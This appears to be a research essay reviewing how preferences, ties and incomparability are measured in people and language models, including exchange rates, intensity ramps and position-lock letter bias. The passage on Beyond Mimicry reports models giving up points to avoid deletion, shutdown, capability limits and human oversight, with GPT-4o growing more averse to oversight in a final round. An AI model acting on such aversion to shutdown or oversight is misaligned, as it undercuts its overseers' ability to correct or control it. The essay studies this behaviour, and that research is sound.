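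Language models have produced the opposite gap. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models for buying and selling prices of ordinary consumer goods, in emotionally neutral wording, and every model tested gave a lower price for selling than for buying. Neither incomparability nor loss aversion predicts this. An agent that repeatedly bought at $6 and sold at $4 would lose $2 each time. The models may simply be giving shop prices when asked about buying and second-hand prices when asked about selling. They included small models such as Qwen3-4B, so frontier systems may behave differently. But for models that answer like this, the gap between the two prices can't measure incomparability.

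*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept that the user would wait longer or feel pain. For pain at half the tolerance threshold, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5, while GPT-4o began to accept at almost €150. Mixtral tended to accept any sum for an extra hour's wait for a food delivery but rejected every sum for this pain. If a model refuses every price, the outcome can't be placed on the money scale. The model might put the price above €1,000, find pain and money incomparable, or object to the deal, and its answers would be the same in all three cases.

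### Exchange rates derived from rankings

Mazeika and colleagues compute prices without asking for any. They describe outcomes as quantities, such as N lives saved in a given country, and collect forced choices between them. After fitting Thurstone's model, they draw a curve through the scores for each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

With a logarithm, every doubling adds the same utility, so going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 adds only as much as going from one to two. An exchange rate is found by setting two curves equal and solving for the quantity. Suppose the curves for countries X and Y both have a slope a of 1, and the intercept b is 2.3 higher for X. One life in X then equals ten in Y, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If the slope for Y is 1.2 instead, one life in X equals about seven in Y, but 100 lives in X equal only about 315 in Y, or roughly three each. A single exchange rate is therefore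 exact only if the two slopes match.

The researchers dropped any good whose curve fitted poorly (a mean squared error above 0.05). This is reasonable for computing rates, but it means the published rates come only from goods for which the answers were orderly.

Their best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they report a similar rate between Christian and atheist lives. Arctotherium's summary of the country results, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, puts Nigerians at the top, Chinese and Japanese below them, and French, Germans and Britons further down. It gives a Nigerian life the value of roughly 20 American ones. Because each country has only one curve, the rates of two countries against a third determine their rate against each other. If the slopes match, one Nigerian life equals two Japanese lives, even if the model was never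 asked to choose between them.

Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny any such bias when asked directly, and they think its forced choices reveal values hidden by that denial. But the word "trade" is a problem, because the models chose which of two implied states of the world they would prefer. Both options were good news, and the prompt didn't say that choosing one rescue meant the people in the other would die. A respondent could read this as a question about which news is more welcome. A rescue in a country with few hospitals might be more welcome because it was less likely, or because the patients had no other way to get help. Someone could answer on that basis without being willing to let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. To test whether a model would make that trade, researchers could have it allocate a simulated medical budget and vary the patients' nationalities.

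The answers are still a reason for concern despite this objection. If a relief agency consistently ranked rescues by nationality, people would be right to worry about how it might spend its money, even if it had never turned anyone away. The answers are better evidence for the order of the countries than for the rate of ten to one, which also depends on the assumed curve. If the rate shifted with the context of the question, the evidence for it would be weaker still.

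The same team measured more directly how models value delayed money. Models chose between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later, and the researchers estimated the later sum at which a model was equally likely to choose either. GPT-4o's valuations followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's do, in which each extra month matters less the further away it is. Here too, the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

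### Intensity ramps

An *intensity ramp* raises a stated penalty step by step to find the level at which a model gives something up to avoid it. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They took it from research showing that some animals will put up with harsher temperatures to reach better food.

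In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its stated goal is to get as many as possible. In one version, picking 3 also brings a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. The model can avoid the pain by picking 2, at the cost of one point. In another version, picking 2 brings pleasure. The researchers ran each level 50 times and fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers that took the three points:

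P(3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × level)))

The *switch point*, where this probability is one half, is at −β₀/β₁. For GPT-4o, β₁ was −1.61 for pain, so each extra level cut the odds of picking 3 by about 80%.

All nine models picked 3 every time when the game involved no pain or pleasure. Four of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, switched away from 3 at some level of pain or pleasure in at least one version of the game. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was. The researchers suggest that safety training may explain this in Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that PaLM 2, which had no such training, may have been cautious because of controls that limit toxic output. Some of the results seem to come from models misunderstanding the wording. When the researchers described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense"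 pain but not "excruciating" pain. The analysis also counted a refusal to play as giving up points, so some apparent trade-offs could have been protests against the game.

Keeling and colleagues don't treat the game as a test of whether models feel anything. A model may have learned how strongly pain motivates people and use that to imitate them, without being motivated by pain itself.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with things that could happen to an AI system: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, human oversight and free time. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 50 runs at each of 11 levels. This gave 48 combinations of model and category. They counted a combination as coherent if the choices changed substantially with the level and always in the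 same direction, either smoothly or in one jump. Only 5 of the 48 (10.4 percent) passed. Another 17 showed what the paper calls weak trade-offs, and 26 (54.2 percent) showed none. (The introduction gives 8.3 percent for the coherent share, which matches the four combinations with a single jump and leaves out the smooth one.)

The 54.2 percent doesn't show that preferences were absent. A model that chose only by points would take all three at every level and fall in this group, yet its preferences would be complete. The same is true of a model that would change its choice only at a level beyond the end of the scale.

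The 10.4 percent figure also comes from a strict rule, which requires the share of answers to move in one direction across all 11 levels. With 50 runs per level, a single stray answer can break the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them as capability restrictions increased, yet the paper classes this as weak. However, the one smooth case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on capability restrictions, comes from a prompt that mistakenly describes the scale in terms of shutdown time.

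The deletion results are easier to interpret because the level stood for a probability. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up a point to avoid even the smallest chance of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40 percent chance but gave up the point once the chance reached 50 percent.

To check whether models avoided these outcomes only to keep scoring in later rounds, the researchers also told them that this was the final round, which should weaken that motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, with its switch point falling from 7.34 to 3.82. GPT-5's aversion to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the aversion was strategic. But the slope only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and this test used 10 runs per level instead of 50, so the smaller sample may explain the lost significance.

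Each of these costs is worth exactly one point at its switch point, so the results can put all of them on one scale, as dollars do. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted switch points were 4.50 for deletion and 1.42 for reduced computing power. By these figures, the model accepts a 40 percent chance of deletion for one point but not a level-2 cut in computing power. Taken literally, this means it would rather face the first than the second, though nobody asked it to choose between them.

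## Telling incomparability from indifference

Fitted scores and single prices cannot represent incomparability. The small improvement test can detect it, and economists have used versions of the test in experiments with real money and goods.

### The small improvement argument

For the recovered books (A, or A+ with ten more) and the reef (B), the argument has four premises about a particular respondent:

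1. She prefers A+ to A.
2. She prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. Her preferences are transitive, so if she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B.

Premises 3 and 4 together rule out indifference between A and B, and premise 2 rules out a preference, so her preferences are incomplete.

The improvement has to be the right size. If she doesn't care about ten more books, premise 1 fails. If A+ were the recovery of a million books, she might prefer it to the reef even though she couldn't rank the reef against A. The test can therefore establish incomparability but not indifference, because if she prefers A+ to the reef, the improvement may have been too large.

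Someone could also reject premise 4. Duncan Luce pointed out in 1956 that a person who can't taste one extra grain of sugar is indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next in a long series where each cup has one more grain, yet may much prefer the first cup to the last. Our respondent might likewise value everything on one scale but notice only differences above some threshold. The reef could then lie between A and A+, too close to either for her to notice a difference.

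A second improvement tests this explanation. Let B+ be the same reef with a few more species surviving. Suppose she prefers B+ to B, but prefers neither A+ to B nor B+ to A. No single scale with a fixed threshold allows this. If A is worth no more than B, then B+ exceeds A by at least as much as it exceeds B. She notices the difference between B+ and B, so she should prefer B+ to A. If A is worth more than B, she should prefer A+ to B for the same reason.

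### What a failed test could mean

If she doesn't prefer the improved option, the simplest interpretation is strict incomparability, meaning that she has no ranking of the reef against the books and neither choice would be a mistake by her own standards. Philosophers have proposed other interpretations, mostly in debates about which things really are better, but the same distinctions apply to preferences.

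Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this relation *parity*. Applied to the reef, her argument starts with recovering one minor book, which is clearly worse than saving the reef, and adds books one at a time until there are 1,000. Chang holds that so small a change can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, so the reef and the 1,000 books must still be comparable. Since the small improvement argument has already ruled out better, worse and equally good, there must be a fourth relation. The weak point is the step-by-step reasoning, which resembles the ancient argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

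John Broome's explanation, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), is that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. On this view, it is indeterminate whether the reef is better than the books, and premise 2 is not strictly true. Each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking with A+ above A, but the reef's position varies between rankings.

Broome's main argument starts from the edges of the disputed range, which must be vague because no exact number of books marks the point where the reef stops being better. He adds a principle: if it is false that the reef is better than the books, but not false that the books are better than the reef, then the books are better. A range of strict incomparability with vague edges would violate this principle, because at its upper edge it would be false that the reef is better but unsettled whether the books are. Broome concludes that the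 whole range is vague. Critics mostly attack the principle.

The remaining possibility is that she has a complete ranking and doesn't know it. Someone who lifts two suitcases of similar weight may be unable to tell which is heavier, although each has a definite weight. Slipping a magazine into one makes it heavier, but the person lifting them still can't tell. The second improvement doesn't rule this out either, because adding a magazine to the other suitcase wouldn't help.

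If she can't rank some pairs because of ignorance, information or reflection should shrink the range of pairs she can't rank. This sign is distinctive, but it doesn't separate the cases cleanly. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) cites Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which can come from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. A person with tentative incompleteness may learn more and form a ranking she didn't have before. Parity, vagueness and strict incomparability are even harder to tell apart in a survey, because all three predict the same answers to the small improvement test.

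### Separating the two by choices alone

A single choice from a pair cannot show whether the chooser is indecisive. *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness* (2005) points out that a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice.

Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok found a way round this in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006). They suppose that a researcher can observe every option a person would be willing to take from a menu, not just the one she ends up with. She is willing to take anything that she doesn't consider worse than something else on the menu. Someone who is indifferent between A and B then behaves differently from someone who can't rank the reef against either set of books:

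| Menu | Willing to take, if indifferent between A and B | Willing to take, if unable to rank B against A or A+ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ |
| A and B | either | either |
| A+ and B | A+ | either |

If a person choosing between A and a slightly better version, A+, finds only A+ acceptable, replacing A with B can show whether she is indifferent between A and B. If they are equally good to her, they are interchangeable, so she should still find only A+ acceptable. If she finds both B and A+ acceptable, her choices show that she is undecided between A and B, without anyone asking how she feels about them.

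Her choices break a standard rule of rational choice, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Offered all three options, she would take A+ or B but not A. She was willing to take A when B was available, so under the axiom, if B is acceptable now, A should be too. Eliaz and Ok propose a weaker rule, which requires her to accept A only if she has been willing to take it in the presence of *every* option she now accepts. She has never been willing to take A when A+ was available, so she may reject it here. An incomplete ranking can explain choices that follow this weaker rule.

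The method needs a third option, because indifference and indecision would look identical if A and B were the only outcomes. It also needs the full set of acceptable options, which a forced choice does not provide.

### Why one scale cannot represent the pattern

Suppose that a respondent who has to choose picks at random whenever she can't rank two outcomes. Over many questions, A and A+ each win half the time against B, and A+ always beats A. Thurstone's formula gives one half only when the gap between two mean scores is zero:

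- P(A ≻ B) = 0.5, so μ(A) = μ(B).
- P(A+ ≻ B) = 0.5, so μ(A+) = μ(B).
- Therefore μ(A+) = μ(A), and the formula predicts P(A+ ≻ A) = 0.5.

The observed rate is 1. Changing the variances doesn't help, because a gap of zero gives one half whatever the variances are.

Fitting software will still return a ranking. If every pair has the same number of answers, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the reef midway between the two sets of books. These scores predict that A+ beats A 82 percent of the time, and that A+ beats the reef and the reef beats A 68 percent of the time each. The respondent holds only the first of these preferences, and 82 percent is too low for it.

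Thurstone's version with a separate variance for each outcome can come much closer. Suppose A+, the reef and A have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a variance of 100 for the reef and 0.1 for each set of books. A+ then beats A about 99 percent of the time, but A+ beats the reef, and the reef beats A, only 52 percent of the time. With 20 answers per pair, the researcher couldn't distinguish 52 percent from 50, and would conclude that the respondent has a complete ranking with very noisy judgments of the reef.

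Adding B+ removes this escape. The four means satisfy

[μ(A+) − μ(B)] + [μ(B+) − μ(A)] = [μ(A+) − μ(A)] + [μ(B+) − μ(B)]

For A+ to beat A and B+ to beat B reliably, the gaps between their scores must be large compared with the noise. The gaps between A+ and B and between B+ and A add up to the same total, so at least one of them must also be large. If each improved outcome beats its original 99 times in 100, Thurstone's formula implies that at least one of them beats the other's original at least 95 times in 100, whatever the variances. One score per outcome plus independent noise therefore can't describe a respondent who reliably prefers each improvement to its original but splits evenly between A+ and B and between B+ and A. A survey can't test for this pattern unless its list includes such near-copies.

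Other random utility models can produce the pattern. If half of someone's answers come from an ordering that puts both sets of books above the reef, and half from one that puts both below it, then A+ always beats A and each beats B half the time. Researchers have fitted this kind of mixture to language models. The pattern therefore rules out a single scale, but it does not show whether the respondent has no ranking or switches between two.

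### Experiments with people

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) in effect ran a series of small improvement tests. Their subjects made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of the subject's chosen colour paid €15. The first urn's contents were known and changed by five balls between questions. The second urn never changed, and nobody in the experiment knew its mix. Subjects could also press a button labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

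A subject who puts one definite value on the unknown urn can be indifferent at most once, because the next question makes the known urn noticeably better or worse. But 17 of the 35 subjects in the main analysis pressed the button more than once, and more than a third pressed it at least three times. (The researchers excluded those of their 55 recruits who made plainly inferior choices at the extremes, but report similar results for the full group.) The button was worded as a statement of indifference, so these subjects said they were indifferent at several different odds. Those can't all have been ties, so even an explicit statement of indifference may hide incomparability.

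Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, comes closest to observing the acceptable sets that Eliaz and Ok assume. His 282 subjects saw 50 menus made from six bundles of gift cards and could tick as many bundles as they liked. An earlier version, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), explains the incentives. At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject. If she had ticked every bundle on it, she received one at random, so ticking a bundle she liked less was risky. If she had ticked only some, she could choose one of those and keep all her cash, or switch to an unticked bundle and lose some cash. Half the subjects could also postpone a choice at a small expected cost.

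Gerasimou compared each person's choices with ordinary utility maximisation and with two models of incomplete preferences. In the first, as in Eliaz and Ok, people accept every option that no other option beats. In the second, they choose only if some option is at least as good as all the rest, and otherwise postpone. Under the second model, ticking two bundles indicates a tie, and postponing indicates that the person can't rank them. About 55 percent of subjects fitted one of the three models well. Utility maximisation best described 33 percent, and incomplete preferences best described 22 percent. Many of that 22 percent showed both ties and bundles they couldn't rank in the same set of choices. The other 45 percent of subjects fitted none of the models well, so the experiment doesn't show that most people have complete preferences.

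Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say that they didn't know how they ranked two gambles. In the main experiment, 639 online participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if it wasn't. In each of 50 comparisons, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". An algorithm used the answers to choose a gamble for the subject in a question she never saw, and it ignored every "don't know". Someone who wanted a good gamble therefore had a reason to report only the preferences she was sure of.

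In this experiment, 39 percent of subjects said "don't know" at least once, but only about 3 percent of all comparisons got that answer. When subjects compared a gamble with itself, 93 percent called it a tie and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. "Don't know" answers also tended to involve gambles with very different payoffs, while ties involved more similar ones, so people seem to use the two answers for different things.

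The same subjects also faced the same comparisons as forced choices, and they reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated when other answers were available. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as indirect signs of incompleteness, and 98 percent of subjects either reversed a preference or reported incompleteness directly. That figure is weak evidence, because if carelessness gave each of about 45 strict answers a 14 percent chance of reversal, only about one subject in a thousand would have no reversals. Nielsen and Rigotti say that they cannot distinguish incompleteness from randomness in choice. Subjects tended to reverse themselves on the same questions that made others say "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles, which is better evidence of incompleteness.

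Forced choices were also less consistent, violating transitivity 4.0 percent of the time. In the free version, the rate was 1.7 percent for strict preferences, or 3.3 percent when violations involving stated ties are included. Comparisons that the subject had called tied or unrankable appeared in 29 percent of the forced violations, but also in 22 percent of the cases without a violation, so they can explain only part of the inconsistency.

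Nielsen and Rigotti's check against theory resembles a small improvement test, but it counts only strict preferences. They asked whether subjects who couldn't rank a gamble against the reference gamble avoided preferring the reference to a gamble that paid more than the unranked one. Most did, but theory predicts the same for gambles that subjects called tied, and the rates were almost identical (87 and 89 percent). A small improvement test would have counted how often subjects still answered "don't know" after the improvement.

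Costa-Gomes and colleagues open with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't decide between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either one on its own. Their experiments offered 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could defer. At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each subject, who made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset they chose, and winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment or £0.50 in the second.

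About a third of the subjects who could defer did so, on close to half of the menus. One subject chose headset v over w and y, and z over the same two, but deferred when offered v and z. Of the 154 subjects who could defer, 71 percent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 percent of the 128 who couldn't.

However, someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict herself. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would also have passed, and the difference fell from 14 percentage points to about 4. A third experiment, with money lotteries, found no significant overall difference in consistency. So there is modest evidence that forcing people to choose makes them less consistent.

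### Laziness, caution and noise

People might also decline to choose because thinking is tiring or because they fear regretting the decision. Costa-Gomes and colleagues' fee was too small to rule this out. In the second experiment, someone who deferred on all 26 menus had a one-in-four chance of paying £0.50, or 12.5 pence on average, to avoid 25 decisions.

Some subjects seem to have had such motives. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to compare, and 58 people deferred on at least one. The researchers excluded these people from the main analysis and report that the results hold when they are included. But the second experiment had no such menus, so the researchers could not identify similar subjects there.

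People did not defer more on larger menus or later in the session, when they were presumably more tired, which is evidence against laziness. Those who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, although it included statements such as "I delay deciding", which a merely cautious person would endorse too. Among subjects forced to choose, 47 percent of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 70 percent of the most decisive third. The gap disappeared when subjects could defer. That is what we'd expect if indecisive people lack some preferences, but a subject who is only reluctant to choose might also answer carelessly when forced.

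Nielsen and Rigotti charged no direct fee for "don't know", so people could have chosen it out of laziness there too. But these answers took the longest, averaging 10.5 seconds compared with 8.8 for a strict preference, although the difference was only marginally significant. The researchers also tested whether people used the answer selectively by hiding some payoffs from 200 new participants. Only 3 percent said "don't know" when one gamble was still clearly better, compared with 36 percent when each gamble had a different hidden payoff, whereas a lazy respondent would have said it in both cases.

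Cettolin and Riedl's control is the most convincing answer to the laziness objection. They replaced the unknown urn with a certain €7.50 and kept the button. Pressing it took no more effort than before, yet 90 percent of the subjects analysed used it at most once. So something about the unknown urn made people delegate repeatedly in the first experiment. When the researchers raised the prize on that urn to €20, about 60 percent of subjects pressed the button more than once, and they tended to press it at higher odds for the known urn than in the first experiment, as we would expect if their preferences were incomplete.

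Caution about unknown odds is harder to rule out. Nielsen and Rigotti note that people can randomise to remove this kind of uncertainty, so someone with complete preferences may have a reason to press the button. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a follow-up in the published version of Cettolin and Riedl's study, which tested whether people would pay a small amount to delegate. Of those who delegated repeatedly, half never paid and about a third always did. Those who always paid apparently liked randomising. If only those who never paid lacked a ranking, roughly a quarter of all subjects would have incomplete preferences, rather than half.

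Noise may reduce the share further. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the possible reasons people mix between options. Noisy choice explained most of the mixing, and incomplete preferences explained only a small part.

The experiment closest to the two-sided test above is a 2006 study by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe. Subjects could commit to a lottery or a sum of cash, each slightly improved, or wait a week and then choose between the unimproved versions. Postponing counted as evidence of incomplete preferences. Laziness is an unlikely motive, since subjects who postponed still had to decide later, and for a smaller reward. But Cettolin and Riedl object that the conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a liking for flexibility. Someone might also wait because she has a ranking that she hasn't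 worked out yet but expects to by next week.

Ignorance about the world is much easier to rule out than ignorance of one's own ranking. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact odds of each gamble, 37 percent still said "don't know" at least once, almost the same as before. The second kind of ignorance may have played a part in the headset experiments. Among subjects who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 percent with each new menu, although nobody gave them any new information. They may have been discovering what they preferred, or settling on a rule and sticking to it.

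## Ties, abstentions and order effects in language models' answers

The people in these experiments could press a button, tick several boxes or say they didn't know, but a language model in a forced-choice survey can only answer "A" or "B". If it gives the same letter after the two options are swapped, each option's pooled win rate is one half, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as a tie.

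### "Always A" as a sign of indifference

When a model chooses the same letter after the two options are swapped, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign of indifference. In an appendix, they observe that a model tends to repeat the same letter across all its unclear pairs. The model may have learned to use that letter to express no preference, but a bias towards one letter would produce the same pattern.

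For their main evidence, they fitted utility models to the answers with and without pooling the two orders. Across a wide range of language models, the pooled version predicted held-out choices markedly better, which they call strong evidence for the indifference reading.

But pooling should improve the fit whatever the letter habit means. Suppose a model always answers "A" when it can't rank two outcomes. A researcher who asks only with the books first will record a decisive win for the books, and the scores will be fitted to a result that came from the order of presentation. Pooling both orders replaces that false win with one half. The better fit suggests that these answers contain little information about the outcomes, which we would expect whether the outcomes are tied, the outcomes are incomparable, or the model has no view on them.

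Averaging can also produce an ordering that appears in none of the separate sets of answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations broke seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity, and came in six sets that differed in severity. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of transitivity violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. A swap between two neighbouring principles was enough to count as a change, but some changes were large. In one set, the violation of physical care moved from worst of the seven to second least bad in Grok's ranking.

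When Wasson and colleagues averaged each pair over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models had an orderly ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. An orderly average is therefore poor evidence that a model's underlying preferences are orderly. The result doesn't show that averaging over orders alone would have the same effect, because the researchers also averaged over different violations.

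Pooling can also hide a preference. Suppose a bias adds 4 to the logit of the letter "A", and a preference for the books adds 1 to the logit of whichever letter labels them. The books then win 99 percent of the time when they come first and 5 percent when they come second, for a pooled rate of 52 percent. Without the bias they would win 73 percent of the time. Ten draws per order are too few to distinguish 52 percent from 50, so the survey would record a tie even though the model prefers the books.

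### The car and the $3,000

Mazeika and colleagues illustrate their reading with a choice between money and a car. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders. It picks the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000 and the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000.

GPT-4o's answers in the example depend on what the options are, so it isn't just printing "A" whatever the question. But indifference and incomparability both predict the same three answers. Someone who can't rank a car against $3,000 may still clearly prefer $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000. The two readings make different predictions only for a sum slightly above or below $3,000, and the published example doesn't include one. By the small improvement argument, an agent that is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and prefers $3,100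 to $3,000, must prefer $3,100 to the car.

| Sum offered against the car | If the car ties with $3,000 | If the car is incomparable with sums around $3,000 | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | car | car | car |
| $3,000 | same letter twice | same letter twice | "A" twice |
| $3,100 | money | same letter twice | not shown |
| $10,000 | money | money | money |

If GPT-4o still answered "A" twice at $3,100, that would rule out an exact tie at $3,000 but not a letter bias. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,100 but have a bias towards "A" strong enough to hide that preference.

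A longer series of sums of money would test this too. Suppose the model has one scale of value and a constant bias of size b towards "A". It then picks the same outcome in both orders only if the two scores differ by more than b, and it answers "A" twice whenever the money's score is within b of the car's, a range 2b wide. If the model also picks $3,100 over $3,000 and $3,200 over $3,100 in both orders, each step is larger than b, so the three sums span more than 2b and can't all fall within that range. Answering "A" twice when each of the three sums is compared with the car would therefore rule out both a tie and a constant bias on a single scale. Cettolin and Riedl's experiment with urns used similar logic.

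Two explanations other than incomparability would remain possible. The order bias may be weaker when both options are sums of money because they are easy to compare. The model may also lack a clear description of the options rather than a ranking of them, since "a car" could mean a wreck or a new saloon. Researchers could reduce this second problem by specifying the car's make, age and condition.

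### Tests with graded improvements

No one appears to have published a small-improvement test on a language model. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) comes closest. It takes outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and varies how good they are. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, which together with the original made a seven-step ladder. Human validators reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was an improvement. The researchers kept 100 ladders and compared every step of each with 30 fixed alternatives, asking for each comparison ten times in each order.

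Each ladder gives a curve of seven win rates against each alternative, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. The researchers count a curve as coherent if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. With reasoning off, 41.3 percent of GPT-5.4's curves were coherent, compared with 58.6 percent with reasoning on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, at 54.1 percent with reasoning off and 74.3 percent with it on. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are, and that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale.

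The rule is strict about dips, since a single fall from 0.50 to 0.48 fails the whole curve, but it lets a flat curve pass. A model whose win rates are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 counts as coherent because the rate never falls. Yet across the three middle steps, the outcome improved twice and still neither won nor lost, which is the pattern a small improvement test is designed to detect. If the model reliably prefers each of those steps to the one below, its preferences can't be complete and transitive unless something like a letter bias is concealing them.

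The experiment already collects almost all the data needed to check this. The researchers ask each model to choose between steps of the same ladder, which shows whether it prefers the improved version, and they ask in both orders. Someone could count how often a win rate near one half stays there after one option is replaced with an improved version that the model prefers. The count would still miss cases of incomparability if the steps were too large.

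### Position lock

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) interprets repeated letters in the opposite way to Mazeika and colleagues. It compares a model that always gives the same letter to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it. If an examiner counterbalances the test by presenting each option equally often under each letter, the student's answers will look perfectly balanced. The researchers call this behaviour *position lock* and treat the resulting 50 percent split as an invalid measurement.

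They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no rule that settled the answer, about workplace trade-offs and conflicts between values. The prompts were in Korean and asked for a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order. The researchers summarised the answers with an index that is 1 if the model always picks the same side of every dilemma and 0 if every dilemma splits evenly:

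index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of answers that favour one designated side. A dilemma counts as locked if the most common letter is the same in both orders.

The three models with low indices, which a reader would normally take as a sign of weak or balanced values, also had the most locked dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 and was locked on all 18, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 with 11 locked, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 with 9. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and had none. Across the nine models, the index and the locked share correlated at −0.986. Won and colleagues give this correlation little weight because a locked dilemma has a P near one half and so adds almost nothing to the index, which means the two measures would be closely related for any set of models.

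A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would appear locked, with the same majority letter in both orders, on about 34 percent of dilemmas, or roughly 6 of 18. DeepSeek and Opus are clearly above that level, but Sonnet's 9 locked dilemmas could be due to chance.

The more informative experiment varied how the researchers queried the models. They first used a typical client program for each model, then queried the same models directly through the developer's programming interface (API), and finally let the models reason before answering. The table gives the number of locked dilemmas, with the index in brackets.

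| Model | Client program | Direct API | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 (0.06) | no usable answers | 4 (0.63) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 (0.34) | 7 (0.66) | 4 (0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (0.48) | 5 (0.79) | 3 (0.67) |

If a repeated letter meant that a model had a settled tie between two courses of action, the tie should remain when the client changes. If DeepSeek's repeated letters meant indifference, then it was indifferent about every dilemma until it could reason, and then preferred one option in most of them. A simpler explanation is that its first answers had little to do with the dilemmas.

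Reasoning probably explains less of the change for Opus than it appears to in the table. Even at maximum effort, in the last condition, Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers. Its index had already risen to 0.66 with reasoning off, when the researchers replaced the client with the direct interface. Clients add their own instructions to the prompt, and adding a typical set of these to direct queries moved Opus's choice rates by 0.17 on average. The further drop from seven locked dilemmas to four is small and depends partly on how one treats exact ties between letters.

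The researchers acknowledge that the new readings may not be the models' real preferences either. Opus favored one side through the client and the other through the direct interface on four of the 18 dilemmas. A model that reasons before answering may also be forming a preference it didn't already have, as a person might when asked to think it over.

The paper leaves open the possibility that GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and the money. GPT-4o chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so it repeated "A" only where the options were close in value or hard to compare. DeepSeek gave the same letter regardless of the dilemma. A pooled win rate of one half doesn't distinguish these cases, so Won and colleagues want every such index published with the share of locked items. That share would identify a model like DeepSeek, but it wouldn't separate ties from incomparability, because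 a model could default to one letter in either case.

Some apparent locks may be scoring errors. When Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose a letter for one dilemma, the team's first scoring program took an "A" or "B" from its explanation and recorded a locked answer.

### Answers of "equal" and "depends"

Researchers can let the model say that it has no preference, instead of inferring this from the answer letters it picks. Mahajan and colleagues did this for abstract comparisons of 16 values, and about half or more of each model's answers were neutral ("Equal Preference" or "Depends"). They used the remaining answers to rank the values, then compared this stated ranking with the one implied by the model's choices in written dilemmas.

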